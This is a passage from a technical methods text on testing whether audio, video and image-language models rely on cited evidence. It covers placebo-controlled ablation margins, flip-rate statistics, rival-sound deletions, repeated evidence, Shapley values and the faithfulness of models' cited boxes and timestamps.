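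Abstentions need a separate count and a clear definition of what qualifies. When Jin and colleagues blacked out every frame, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the prescribed refusal, "There are none.", for 35% of questions. Counting refusals in any wording raised the figure to 88%. A tester who scores all these replies as wrong can't tell whether a model has lost access to the event or become more cautious. One remedy is to force the model to answer in the required form. With this constraint, Time-R1's accuracy still fell 41 points more when the event was missing than when other frames were missing, so refusals don't explain that loss.

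Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-MFA* how much non-answers can distort a comparison. They asked models to diagnose why AI agents had failed at tasks, and scored an empty reply as zero. Tools for searching the records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.31 points out of 100, mainly because it replied more often. Its score hardly changed on the cases it answered both with and without the tools, but Kimi K2.6 gained 21.23 points on the cases it answered both ways.

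### Why correct answers get worse after any edit

Ablation tests usually start from correct answers, because the question is whether those answers depended on the evidence. This selection alone produces flips from right to wrong. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options. It gets a quarter of the questions right, and the tester keeps only those. After any edit, the model guesses again and gets 75% of them wrong, so the edit appears to have caused the errors even though the model never used the input.

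Real models mix knowledge with guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the other 400, getting 100 of those right. A harmless edit makes it guess those 400 again. It loses 75 of its 100 correct guesses and gains 75 of the 300 it had wrong, so its accuracy stays at 70%. But 75 of the 700 originally correct answers have changed, a flip rate of 10.7%.

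The expected flip rate for a placebo removal is also 10.7%, because the tester chose the questions based on the original run and both edited runs start from the same lucky answers. Suppose that removing the evidence also turns 200 of the known answers into guesses. Of these, 150 become wrong, and the flip rate rises to 225/700, or 32.1%. Subtracting the placebo flip rate leaves 21.4 points, all due to removing the evidence.

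This is still an underestimate, since 200 of the 700 answers, or 28.6%, depended on the evidence. Fifty of those 200 stayed correct after the evidence was removed because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Dividing 21.4 by 0.75 recovers the true figure if the model guesses evenly once the evidence is gone. The cancellation also assumes that the two removals disturb the model's guesses equally, which is another reason to match their sizes.

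Testing only correct answers also hides every answer that an edit improves. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models which rule, if any, showed that two shop listings were for different products. Removing the images lowered average accuracy by 17.5 points, but removing the titles raised it by 8.2 points, with gains in all ten models. The gains came from pairs that broke no rule, where differences in wording had apparently misled the models. On pairs that did break a rule, accuracy fell without the titles. A test of correct answers alone would have found only the harm, so it is worth running the edits on wrong answers too.

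### A paired example

Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly, and the tester reruns each one with the evidence removed and with a placebo removed:

| | Flips under placebo | Survives placebo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips without evidence | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Survives without evidence | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The flip rates are 25% and 15%, a difference of 10 points. The 40 answers that flip both times and the 280 that never flip have no effect on this difference, which depends only on the 60 and the 20. With *b* = 60, *c* = 20 and *n* = 400, the approximate 95% interval is

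(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = 0.10 ± 1.96 × √76/400,

or 5.7 to 14.3 points. Treating the two flip rates as if they came from different sets of questions would widen it to between 4.5 and 15.5.

The McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between the 60 and the 20. If both removals were equally harmful, an answer that flipped under only one of them would be equally likely to flip under either, like a coin toss. Eighty tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 20 less than once in 100,000 tries. *ARGORA* (2026), a paper on structured debate between language models, explains that the test leaves out the other answers because they indicate how hard the questions are, but not which condition is better.

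The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. If eighty answers changed under only one of the two removals, the split could be 40–40, which is no evidence that either removal did more harm. Even a test that accounts for direction can miss effects that cancel out. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness tests of medical AI, simulated probability changes of 0.10, upward in some cases and downward in others. The McNemar test detected them at most 5.2% of the time, close to its false-alarm rate. Removing a segment could likewise weaken some answers and strengthen others, so it is worth checking the spread of the individual margins as well as their average.

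If the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) states this in its protocol and warns against taking such a result as evidence of no effect. With 6 and 2 flips among 40 answers, the difference would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about −3.5 to 23.5.

### Questions that share a recording

Both the interval and the McNemar test assume that the 400 answers are independent. They aren't if the questions come from 100 recordings with four questions each. A noisy recording may make all four answers fragile, and a badly placed edit may damage all four. If answers about the same recording have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 4.1 to 15.9 points.

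A bootstrap handles this even when the correlation is unknown. The tester draws 100 recordings at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all of each recording's questions and calculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Jin and colleagues resample by video this way because the 200 questions in their main audit came from only 79 videos.

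A tester who makes several placebo draws per question should average the results, so that an answer that flips under one of three placebos counts as a third of a flip. Counting it as a full flip would inflate the placebo rate. If each draw independently flips 15% of answers, 39% of answers will flip in at least one of three draws. Fractional flips don't fit the McNemar test, but they work with the bootstrap.

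*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin with its interval. The benchmark has 102 web-research questions, each with a checklist of conclusions needed to reach the answer. Qwen3-VL-235B answered every question once with its image and once without. The main score gives credit for a conclusion only if the reply also states the conclusions it rests on. The images raised this score from 21.6% to 34.2%, a gain of 12.6 points. The 95% interval for the gain, computed from 10,000 resamples of the 102 questions, was 6.9 to 18.9 points.

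Final-answer accuracy rose from 3.9% to 7.8%, or from four correct answers to eight. Even if no answer got worse, four improvements would happen by chance one time in eight. The checklist score is stronger evidence because it is based on more than 1,200 conclusions. The interval concerns the image as a whole, since Guo and colleagues used no placebo. The same model also judged the replies, but both scores still rose under every other judge the researchers tried.

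### Comparing two models

Two models rarely get the same questions right, so comparing their average margins over their own correct answers can mislead. Suppose two models each average 0.60 nats on 300 questions they both answer correctly, and the second also gets 100 more right from the text prior, with margins of zero. The second model's overall average falls to 0.45 nats, although on the shared questions it depends on the evidence as much as the first.

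Jin and colleagues therefore compare models on the questions both answer correctly. In their main dataset, this left between 55 and 143 of the 200 questions. When they used each model's own correct answers instead, the differences between models changed by at most 0.10 nats per token. Results for the questions that only one model gets right are still worth reporting separately, because the more accurate model's advantage comes from those questions. Using the same placebo segments for both models removes another source of chance differences.

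If the models differ in their training, the bootstrap misses the variation that comes from the random seed. Training the same model twice on the same data with different seeds gives two slightly different models. Jin and colleagues did this for two training recipes and compared the two models in each pair under masking. The margins differed by 0.06 nats per token in one pair (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10) and by 0.15 in the other (0.08 to 0.23). Neither interval includes zero, so anyone judging by the intervals alone would have mistaken random variation for an effect of training.

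They took the furthest end of these intervals, 0.23 nats per token, as the smallest difference their masking test could detect, and counted only larger differences as effects. The threshold was 0.31 when they replaced frames with ones from another video. Two pairs give only a rough estimate of how much two models can differ by chance, so both thresholds are approximate.

They also don't carry over to other prompts. Another pair of seeds differed by 0.02 under the prompt used in training, but by 0.78 after the instruction was reworded. Scores also depend on software. The same base model, not trained for the task, scored 48.0% on one computing setup and 50.7% on another, so both models in a comparison should run on the same setup. If two published models were each trained only once, a difference between them describes those two models but is weak evidence about the methods that produced them.

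### The minimum to report

*FutureBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle text that conflicts with their knowledge, is a good example of how to report the statistics. It gives the number of answers that changed in each direction, the paired difference, the exact McNemar test and bootstrap intervals. It also names one comparison as its main test and labels the others exploratory, which matters because twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average.

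For an ablation margin to be interpretable, a report should state at least:

- the model version, the prompt, the answer format and whether the model reasoned before answering;
- how the tester found and checked the evidence segment, and how much of the input it covers;
- what replaced the evidence, and how many placebo segments of the same size received the same edit;
- which answer the tester scored, whether the model generated it anew, and the unit (nats per answer, nats per token, log odds or percentage points);
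- how many questions and separate recordings the test began with, and how many remained after each exclusion;
- the evidence, placebo and total drops beside the margin or, for generated answers, the full table of flips;
- the number of abstentions under each version of the input, and what counted as one;
- a 95% interval, whether it comes from resampling questions or recordings, and, for a claim about training, the difference between two seeds.

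## When a large or a small margin misleads

The margin can mislead even a tester who has followed every step so far. It may be large only because the placebo was a weak control, or small because the input contained the evidence twice.

### Rival sounds

If the placebo for the park recording is a quiet stretch, a positive margin shows only that the bark matters more than near-silence does. Zhang and colleagues set a harder test. They delete every other sound in a mixture in turn, then check whether deleting the target costs more support than deleting its most influential rival. They call the test TRACE, a name it happens to share with Morais and colleagues' benchmark. Its quantities are:

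- answer score: M = log p("present") − log p("absent")
- target drop: Δ_t = M(mixture) − M(mixture without the target)
- rival drop: Δ_j = M(mixture) − M(mixture without rival *j*)
- ranking statistic: H = Δ_t − max(0, largest Δ_j)

H is also the lowest score among the versions that contain the target, minus the score of the version that doesn't. If H is positive, every version with the target outscores the version without it. If H is zero or negative, the answer fails the test.

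In the creaking-door example, Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 3.63 for the mixture, 2.87 without the creak and 0.88 without the footsteps, so H = 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99. An ordinary placebo could easily have hidden the larger drop without the footsteps. If silencing a quiet stretch had lowered the score by 0.10, the creak's margin would have been about 0.65 on the same scale, and the model would have seemed to depend on the creak.

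The model answers "present" whenever M is above zero, so it was wrong about the version without the creak. No other cut-off would have sorted all three versions correctly, because any cut-off low enough to accept the creak alone (0.88) also accepts the footsteps alone (2.87). If the footsteps alone had scored 0.50, the model would still have been wrong, but a cut-off of 0.70 would have sorted all three correctly. In most of the errors that deletion exposes, the scores are in the right order and only the cut-off is wrong. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the target, the models still answered "present" in 27.3% of the cases they had originally got right, but the order was wrong in only 5.6%.

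The full test has 64 groups of three sounds, and each sound takes a turn as the target. The target is 5 decibels louder than its rivals combined, equally loud or 5 decibels quieter. It has one rival or two, and they overlap it fully or partly. This gives 3,456 mixtures, which all eight models heard. Of their 18,911 correct answers, 1,184 failed, or 6.3% (95% interval 4.9% to 7.8%). The failures divide as follows, as percentages of each model's correct answers:

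| Model | Accuracy (%) | Deleting the target didn't lower the score (%) | It did, but deleting a rival cost at least as much (%) | All failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 84.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 74.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with AHA training | 72.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 68.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
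| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 62.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 46.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

A tester who deleted only the target would find the failures in the third column but miss those in the fourth, which make up 42.5% of the total. For example, MiMo-Audio-7B is among the three best models by the target-only check but has the third-highest failure rate overall.

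Zhang and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations for the failures. The failure rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the target went from 5 decibels louder than its rivals to 5 decibels quieter, and most of that rise remained under the loudness control described earlier. They also retested three of the models after giving each target new rivals, and did this five times. Among answers that were correct with both the old and the new rivals, 10.8% failed with the old ones and 10.6% with the new, so the failures don't come from a few unlucky pairings. Adding a second rival raised the failure rate from 4.0% to 8.3%, partly because it gave each answer another chance to fail. When they counted only one randomly chosen rival, the rate still rose to 6.5%.

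The choice of target matters much more. In the fifth of sound categories with the most failures, 22.3% of correct answers failed, compared with 0.8% in the fifth with the fewest. Using different recordings of the same categories narrowed this gap from 20.9 to 15.7 points, so particular clips accounted for some of it. An average over categories can therefore hide a model's poor results on a few of them.

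Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial detector that responds only to the total loudness of a mixture and cannot tell one sound from another. It still passed 55.0% of the time, because deleting the target often removed the most energy. A positive H shows that some cut-off would separate the versions of this one mixture, but not that the model recognises a creak or that the same cut-off would work on the next mixture. H also doesn't measure how far the score rises when a rival sound is removed, so a rival can have a large effect in that direction even when H is positive.

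Ordinary placebos are still needed alongside rivals, because a placebo of equal size controls for the damage an edit does, while a rival tests whether the model has confused one event with another. In a natural recording, where nobody can delete one sound cleanly, a reasonable substitute is to place one of the removals on another distinct event and report the resulting drop separately.

### Evidence that occurs twice

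Suppose that the dog in the park barks twice, and that a model correctly answers "yes" to two questions about the recording. The probabilities of "yes" are invented:

| What the tester removes | "Does a dog bark?" | "Does it bark more than once?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The first bark | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The second bark | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Both barks | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Assume that placebo removals have no effect. For the first question, each bark has a margin of zero, although removing both lowers the correct answer's log-probability by log(0.90/0.30), or 1.10 nats. For the second question, each bark has a margin of 1.10 nats. The separate margins add up to 0 for the first question and 2.20 nats for the second, but the two barks together account for 1.10 nats in both cases.

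The problem is well known from older work on explaining neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a small network with two inputs, both set to 1, where setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes the same effect in a photograph of two zebras, where the stripes of both animals support the answer "zebra".

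Video is especially prone to it because neighbouring moments look alike. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* breaks down the deletion results described earlier by training set, for the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had first answered correctly:

| Training set | Questions | Random segment deleted (% still correct) | Marked evidence deleted (% still correct) | Difference (points) |
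|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | 573 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 6.6 |
| CG-Bench | 379 | 95.4 | 89.4 | 6.0 |
| Video-Thinker-10K | 331 | 93.8 | 81.9 | 11.9 |
| Seeker-173K | 838 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 14.8 |

When a model still answers correctly without the marked evidence, either it can answer from the text or the rest of the video contains the evidence too. The paper tries to separate these explanations on four benchmarks, where the model kept about 90% of its correct answers without the marked evidence. Accuracy from the text alone was about 40%, and the paper attributes most of the other 50 points to the remaining frames. That probably overstates the frames' share, because the 40% covers all questions, while the 90% covers only those the model got right with the video, which are likely to be easier to answer from the text as well. Repeated evidence is still clearly part of the explanation, since in three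 examples from NExT-GQA the model was wrong without the video but right when only the marked span was removed.

To remove both explanations, the researchers built ReliaNeedle, a set of 725 videos with one question each. They inserted a real clip of someone doing something, about 15 seconds long on average, into an unrelated video and asked about the clip. Two people checked 1,000 candidates and discarded 275, including 32 answerable without the clip and 46 whose clip shared content with the surrounding video. When the researchers deleted the clip, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell below 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the evidence in the older datasets had barely changed the same model's accuracy, so the small margins there came largely from the questions and their annotations.

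Correct answers about absence can also hide real use of the input. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) give the example of a model that correctly reports a mismatch between a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, and still reports a mismatch when the picture is removed. Someone testing only accuracy would conclude that the picture hadn't mattered. Likewise, a correct "no" when asked whether a dog barks may depend on the whole recording, which contains no bark to remove.

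### Answers that are too certain

When a model is almost certain of its answer, log-probabilities and flip rates hardly change if the answer loses support. Log odds solve most of this problem, but a computer stores probabilities with finite precision, so one very close to 1 can round to exactly 1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) inserted an invented word into a text classifier's training data as a sure sign of one category. The word alone then drove the category's probability to exactly 1, so the effect of anything else could not be measured. To avoid infinite odds, *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* keeps every probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999. This caps the log odds at 9.21, so a fall in the odds from a million to one to ten thousand to one would count as no change. Two of the models it tested had average log odds of 8.7 and 8.8 on the full videos, so many of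 their answers must have been at or near the cap.

Log odds can also exaggerate differences between models. VideoChat-R1.5, which was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is far more confident than the original, with average log odds of 6.5 compared with 1.9. Deleting the segment that each model had cited, rather than a random one, lowered the log odds by 2.86 for VideoChat-R1.5 and 1.15 for the original, which suggests that VideoChat-R1.5 depended on its segment more than twice as much. But its accuracy fell by less, 12.3 points compared with 15.6. The paper therefore divides the average difference in log odds by the model's average log odds. This gives 0.44 for VideoChat-R1.5 and 0.60 for the original, the same order as the accuracy losses. On this scale, 1 means that deleting the segment typically lowers the answer's probability to about 0.5. Dividing makes sense for comparing models, but the undivided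 difference is still worth reporting, because a change in either the difference or the model's confidence will change the ratio.

### Removing several segments together

Removing every occurrence of repeated evidence at once raises the margin for the first question in the toy case from 0 to 1.10. But it is hard to know which parts of an input to remove together. A ten-second recording has 20 half-second windows, which form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

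A margin can be small because the ablation leaves the same object visible elsewhere in the input. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models to name an object and mark it with a box before answering. In ordinary videos, the boxes covered about two of the 16 frames, although the named object was visible in 14. Blacking out the boxes changed 2.3% of correct answers, compared with 2.1% for boxes of the same size elsewhere, a margin of 0.2 points. When the researchers used a detector to find the object in every frame and blacked it out everywhere, 10.2% of answers changed, compared with 5.5% for the matching control, a margin of 4.7 points. The control's rate also rose because this edit hid much more of each video.

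Removing one region at a time does work for questions that need every region. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming v2*, generate such questions automatically. One question requires finding a flight number on a boarding pass, then the gate, then an icon for a nearby service. They hide each region in turn and check whether another model can still answer. They discard a question only if two or more regions prove unnecessary, because a neighbouring crop may still show part of a hidden region and single responses vary. This rule also removes questions with two interchangeable regions, since each will seem unnecessary while the other is visible. It keeps questions with only one unnecessary region.

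A tester who doesn't know where the evidence is repeated can remove more and more of the input until the answer changes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covered a quarter, then half, then three quarters of each picture with grey squares, keeping the earlier squares in place. Across twelve benchmarks, the answer stayed the same at every stage for 48.1% of questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 53.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 65.0% with LLaVA-7B. An unchanged answer could mean that the evidence was repeated, that the model had a strong text prior, or that the squares missed the evidence, so the test also needs a no-input run. Each stage also needs a placebo removal of the same size, which is impossible once the removal exceeds half of the input.

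### Keeping or inserting only the evidence

Sufficiency tests can detect repeated evidence that removing one part at a time misses. If a clip contains two barks, either one alone is enough to answer "Does a dog bark?". The tester has to try each candidate part, because an automatic search for the smallest sufficient part will usually stop after finding one. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested such a search on images with two equally useful patches and found that it tended to select only one of them.

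The input kept after an ablation can contain unintended clues. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about a route through a simulated house. When asked how many rooms the route had visited, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 28.4% without images and 67.2% with only the frames that supported the answer. But the number of frames equalled the correct number of rooms in 69 of the 116 questions, so counting the images without looking at their content would have scored 59.5%. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the content of the frames was sufficient. Garg and colleagues warn that the remaining difference of about 8 points doesn't measure the contribution of vision either, since the model may combine the count with other clues. Supplying the same number of images for every question would remove the count as a clue.

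A keep-only test can also fail because the kept part is incomplete. Some questions asked whether an object had disappeared by the end of the route, but the supporting frames were those in which it was first and last visible, so they never showed it missing. Accuracy on these questions was 33.3% with the supporting frames and 36.3% with no images.

*When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* filters training data for questions whose marked video span is both sufficient and necessary. Two large models, acting as judges, must both answer correctly from the full video and from the span alone, and incorrectly when the span is deleted. Only about 2,000 of 20,000 existing training examples passed, so such spans are rare. A larger set built with the same filter behaves as intended: of the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally answered correctly, it still got 94.9% right after a random deletion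 but only 13.6% after the evidence was deleted. Part of that drop comes from selection, because the filter favours questions whose remaining frames suggest a wrong answer. The judges' results also describe the span, not the model under test, which may use the evidence differently.

Inserting evidence where it was absent avoids the problem of repeats, provided that the host recording contains none of its own. Adding one bark to a quiet recording would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.90, and adding a second would change nothing. Insertion is also the natural test for answers about absence, because adding a bark should change a correct "no" to "yes". The control is an unrelated sound of the same length in the same place. The tester should also confirm that the model answers "no" beforehand. Insertion makes the recording less realistic, however. A clip spliced into an unrelated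 video may stand out for reasons unrelated to the question, so a model could find ReliaNeedle's clips more easily than the same events in ordinary footage.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid choosing between removing one segment and removing many. Start with everything hidden, reveal the segments one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the answer's score. A segment's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With *n* segments and v(S) as the score when only the set S is visible, the value of segment *j* is

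φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *j*) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain *j*, and |S| is the number of segments in it.

For "Does a dog bark?", whichever bark comes first adds 1.10 nats and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets 0.55. These values add up to the full 1.10, a clear improvement on two margins of zero. However, each bark also gets 0.55 for "Does it bark more than once?", where whichever comes second adds all 1.10 nats. The values therefore don't distinguish interchangeable evidence from evidence that works only in combination.

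The tester can separate these cases by calculating the interaction v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is −1.10 for the first question and +1.10 for the second. A negative value indicates redundancy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* checked a pairwise index of this kind by planting interchangeable words in its classifier's training data. On those items, the index scored 0.901 out of 1 at identifying the type of evidence. The same test could not validate the index for words that were meant to have an effect only together, because each planted word had a considerable effect alone.

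Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values to compare whole modalities. Their method, MM-SHAP, calculates a value for every text token and image patch, ignores the signs, and reports each modality's share of the total:

text share = Σ|φ_text| / (Σ|φ_text| + Σ|φ_image|)

On captions with one altered phrase, the average text share for models from before 2023 was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Because the share doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, it can also be measured for wrong answers and for the mismatched dog picture. Researchers have since extended the approach to models that generate text, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies it to speech recognition from sound and video.

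A modality's share does not measure evidence dependence, though. The share ignores signs, so two patches with effects of +0.5 and −0.5 count as 1.0 even though they cancel in the answer. It is also relative to the text, which includes the question that any model needs. In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, audio had a share of 23% in Qwen-Audio and 50% in MU-LLaMA, yet Qwen-Audio was the more accurate of these two early models, at 44% compared with 30%. When Qwen-Audio answered a question about a sound effect with "bell", the audio that supported that word was concentrated where the bell rang. The researchers found the same pattern in other questions about single sounds, but they located only 13 such questions, so this is an observation and not a measurement. They also note that the audio windows, about a tenth of a second long in a ten-second clip with 100 text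 tokens, may be too short to contain anything meaningful.

Exact Shapley values require a run on every subset of segments, so the number of runs doubles with each added segment. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2*p* + 1 subsets for *p* tokens, or about 81 runs for a typical caption and picture. A margin with three placebos takes five runs, or six with a no-input run. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* reports 41 minutes on one GPU for five runs on each of ReliaNeedle's 725 questions. At the same speed, 81 runs per question would take about 11 hours, which is practical for a small model and a few hundred questions. For most purposes, a joint removal based on a sensible guess about the repeats takes much less compute and is easier to interpret.

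### Asking about another event

A tester can also leave the edits alone and change the question. Suppose that a recording contains a bark and a doorbell, and that removing each sound produces these drops in the correct answer's log-probability (again invented):

| Question | Bark removed (nats) | Doorbell removed (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dog bark? | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Does a doorbell ring? | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

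The difference changes sign between the two questions, so the part of the input that the model relies on more changes with the question. If the edit around the bark had just done more damage, the first column would have been larger for both questions. Neither question needs a separate placebo, because the two edits serve as controls for each other.

Jin and colleagues use a stricter version in which the answer also stays fixed. They take videos with two marked events, A and B, ask about A, and score A's interval. They call the drop from masking A minus the drop from masking B the partner contrast. Then they ask about B but still score A's interval. Masking B can affect the score of this wrong answer. One likely reason is that a model that can't find B declines to answer, which makes every interval less probable, including A's. In most of the models they had trained to depend on evidence,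 the change in the contrast reversed sign with the question.

This test needs two separate events in one input and a model that understands both questions. Its result is also ambiguous when the events are related. If the doorbell makes the dog bark, removing the doorbell sound may reasonably weaken the answer about barking.

### The model or the test

One could object that the margin therefore measures the test's design. ReliaNeedle gives the strongest support for this objection, since the same model can seem to ignore the evidence or depend on it almost completely, depending on the questions. The margin also depends on how the input is edited. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining predictions, lists as a known weakness of deletion and insertion scores that they depend strongly on what replaces the removed part. Accordingly, Lan and colleagues claim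 only "evidence dependence under the specified intervention" in their work on medical images.

The objection is right about the size of a single margin. A margin of 0.6 nats depends on the model, the questions and the edit together, and no control can make it a measure of the model alone. The objection is much weaker against comparisons, because if two models face the same questions and edits, the design can't by itself explain why their margins differ. The design can still favour one model, for instance if it copes better with black boxes. Repeating the comparison with a second, quite different edit controls for this. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaced image regions with the wrong part of the picture, with random noise, or with a mask over the marked evidence. The effects differed in size, but the comparison between models came out the same way each time. Jin and colleagues'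 results were less consistent. The models they had trained also had clearly higher margins when patches of the frames were scrambled, an edit absent from training, but only slightly higher margins under noise and blur. The margins were still higher when the researchers used another team's annotations, which answers the worry that one group's idea of the evidence had produced the result.

Interpreting a near-zero margin requires a positive control, a set of items known to require the evidence. Without one, the margin could mean either that the model ignores the evidence or that the test can't detect its use. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* reports this check on ReliaNeedle. The confidence-scaled score exceeded 1 when the deleted span matched the inserted clip, and turned negative once the span had moved far enough to miss the clip entirely. Zhang and colleagues did something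 similar with two artificial detectors, one that responded only to the target and never failed their test, and one that ignored the target and always failed.

ReliaNeedle also checked its ranking of nine systems without deleting anything. It had a much larger model answer questions from only the segments each system had cited, and compared the model's accuracy with that from random segments of equal length. The resulting order agreed closely with the order from deletion (a rank correlation of 0.92). This check can show that a segment is informative, but not that the system which cited it had used it. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that damage from deleting frames produced the ranking.

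Systems that regenerate part of their input need one more control. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) studies a video agent that redraws its retrieved evidence before answering, so its answer can change even when the tester changes nothing. The paper compares runs on scrambled evidence with an equal number of "sham" runs on intact evidence, keeping the frames, timestamps and prompts the same. Jin and colleagues point out that a sham run varies whether an edit happens, while a placebo varies where it happens. A tester would want both for this kind of agent, because a sham run can't show whether the location of the edit mattered.

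## Whether cited regions and timestamps show what the answer used

Some models can cite where their evidence is. A model asked about the park recording might reply, "Yes, a dog barks at four seconds." The citation is accurate if the cited place contains what the model reported there, which someone can check here by listening for the bark at four seconds. It is faithful only if the answer depends on that place. The model could have answered "yes" because of the jingling collar and found the bark only when it had to cite a time.

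A citation can also be faithful without being accurate. Suppose the model cites the seventh second, where only the collar jingles, and silencing that second turns "yes" into "no". The model was wrong about what the recording contains there, but it correctly cited what its answer depended on. A person or a detector can check accuracy by examining the cited place, but checking faithfulness requires an ablation.

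### Blacking out the model's own citations

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran this ablation on two small video models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B. They first trained the models to write a chain of steps before answering. Each step answers a small question and cites a stretch of time and a box in the picture. Some training chains came from CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Its questions come with programs that identify the relevant objects exactly. Others came from NExT-QA, a set of questions about real videos with no marked evidence. For these, a larger model with access to the correct answer wrote the steps, and the detector Grounding DINO supplied the boxes.

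The self-citation test runs each question three times: on the original video, with every region the model cited blacked out, and with boxes of the same size blacked out at random positions on the same frames. The "cite gap" is the share of correct answers that flip in the second run minus the share that flip in the third. The cite gap is an ablation margin in flip rates, with the model's citation as the evidence segment. The model writes a new chain in each run, but the test scores only the answer.

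Other removals help to interpret the gap. Blacking out every frame shows how many answers depend on the video at all. On CLEVRER, the annotations also made it possible to black out the correct evidence boxes, or the decisive object throughout the video. These are the pooled results:

| What was blacked out | Correct answers that flipped (%) | Flips under placebo (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
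|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER: cited boxes | 9.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 (4.5 to 6.0) |
| CLEVRER: annotated evidence boxes | 14.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 (6.7 to 8.5) |
| CLEVRER: decisive object, all frames | 56.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 (47.9 to 51.1) |
| NExT-QA: cited boxes | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| NExT-QA: cited entity, all frames | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 (3.9 to 5.6) |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates. The last row covers two trained models and the others cover five.)

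One model, trained on both kinds of chain, produced citations that mattered on CLEVRER, where the cite gap was 8.9 points, but hardly mattered on NExT-QA, where it was 0.3. The models did use the real videos for some answers, since blacking out every frame flipped 29% of the correct NExT-QA answers. Even among the answers that flipped, blacking out the cited boxes flipped 4.5%, compared with 3.9% for the placebo.

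Badly placed boxes don't explain the small gap either. On NExT-QA, about 60% of the cited boxes matched Grounding DINO's with an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with under 20% of random boxes of the same size. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy count this as passing a grounding check, which is generous because the same family of detector had supplied the training boxes, and a manual check found the named thing in the box in only 52% of 301 steps. Although a detector can confirm that a citation is accurate, matching the detector did not identify the citations that mattered. On questions where every cited box matched, the models' gaps still ranged only from −0.1 to 1.1 points, and on CLEVRER the gap was about as large for badly placed boxes as for well-placed ones.

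The larger gap in the table's last row, 10.3 points where the model had correctly answered "yes", indicates that repeated evidence accounts for part of the NExT-QA result. The training may also have contributed, because each NExT-QA chain appeared once with a correct option and once with a wrong one, so the same boxes led to both "yes" and "no". The experiments don't separate the effect of this training from the effect of the citation format.

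A positive gap can also mislead. One model, trained only on NExT-QA chains, placed just 15% of its CLEVRER boxes on the objects it named, yet had a cite gap of 3.0 points. When the placebo box covered another object instead of empty floor, the gap fell to 0.7 points, with an interval that included zero. The model's boxes therefore mattered more than background, but not detectably more than other objects. Models that wrote no chains also depended on the annotated evidence about as much as those that did, so a chain can cite pixels the answer depends on without causing that dependence.

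The citations were also unstable. On NExT-QA, when a random mask left the answer unchanged, the models cited the same box again in only 52% to 55% of steps. The researchers trained these small models themselves, so the rates may not hold for larger systems. The same test can still be run on those systems, because it requires only the video, the model's citations and a few reruns.

### Right answers with badly placed evidence

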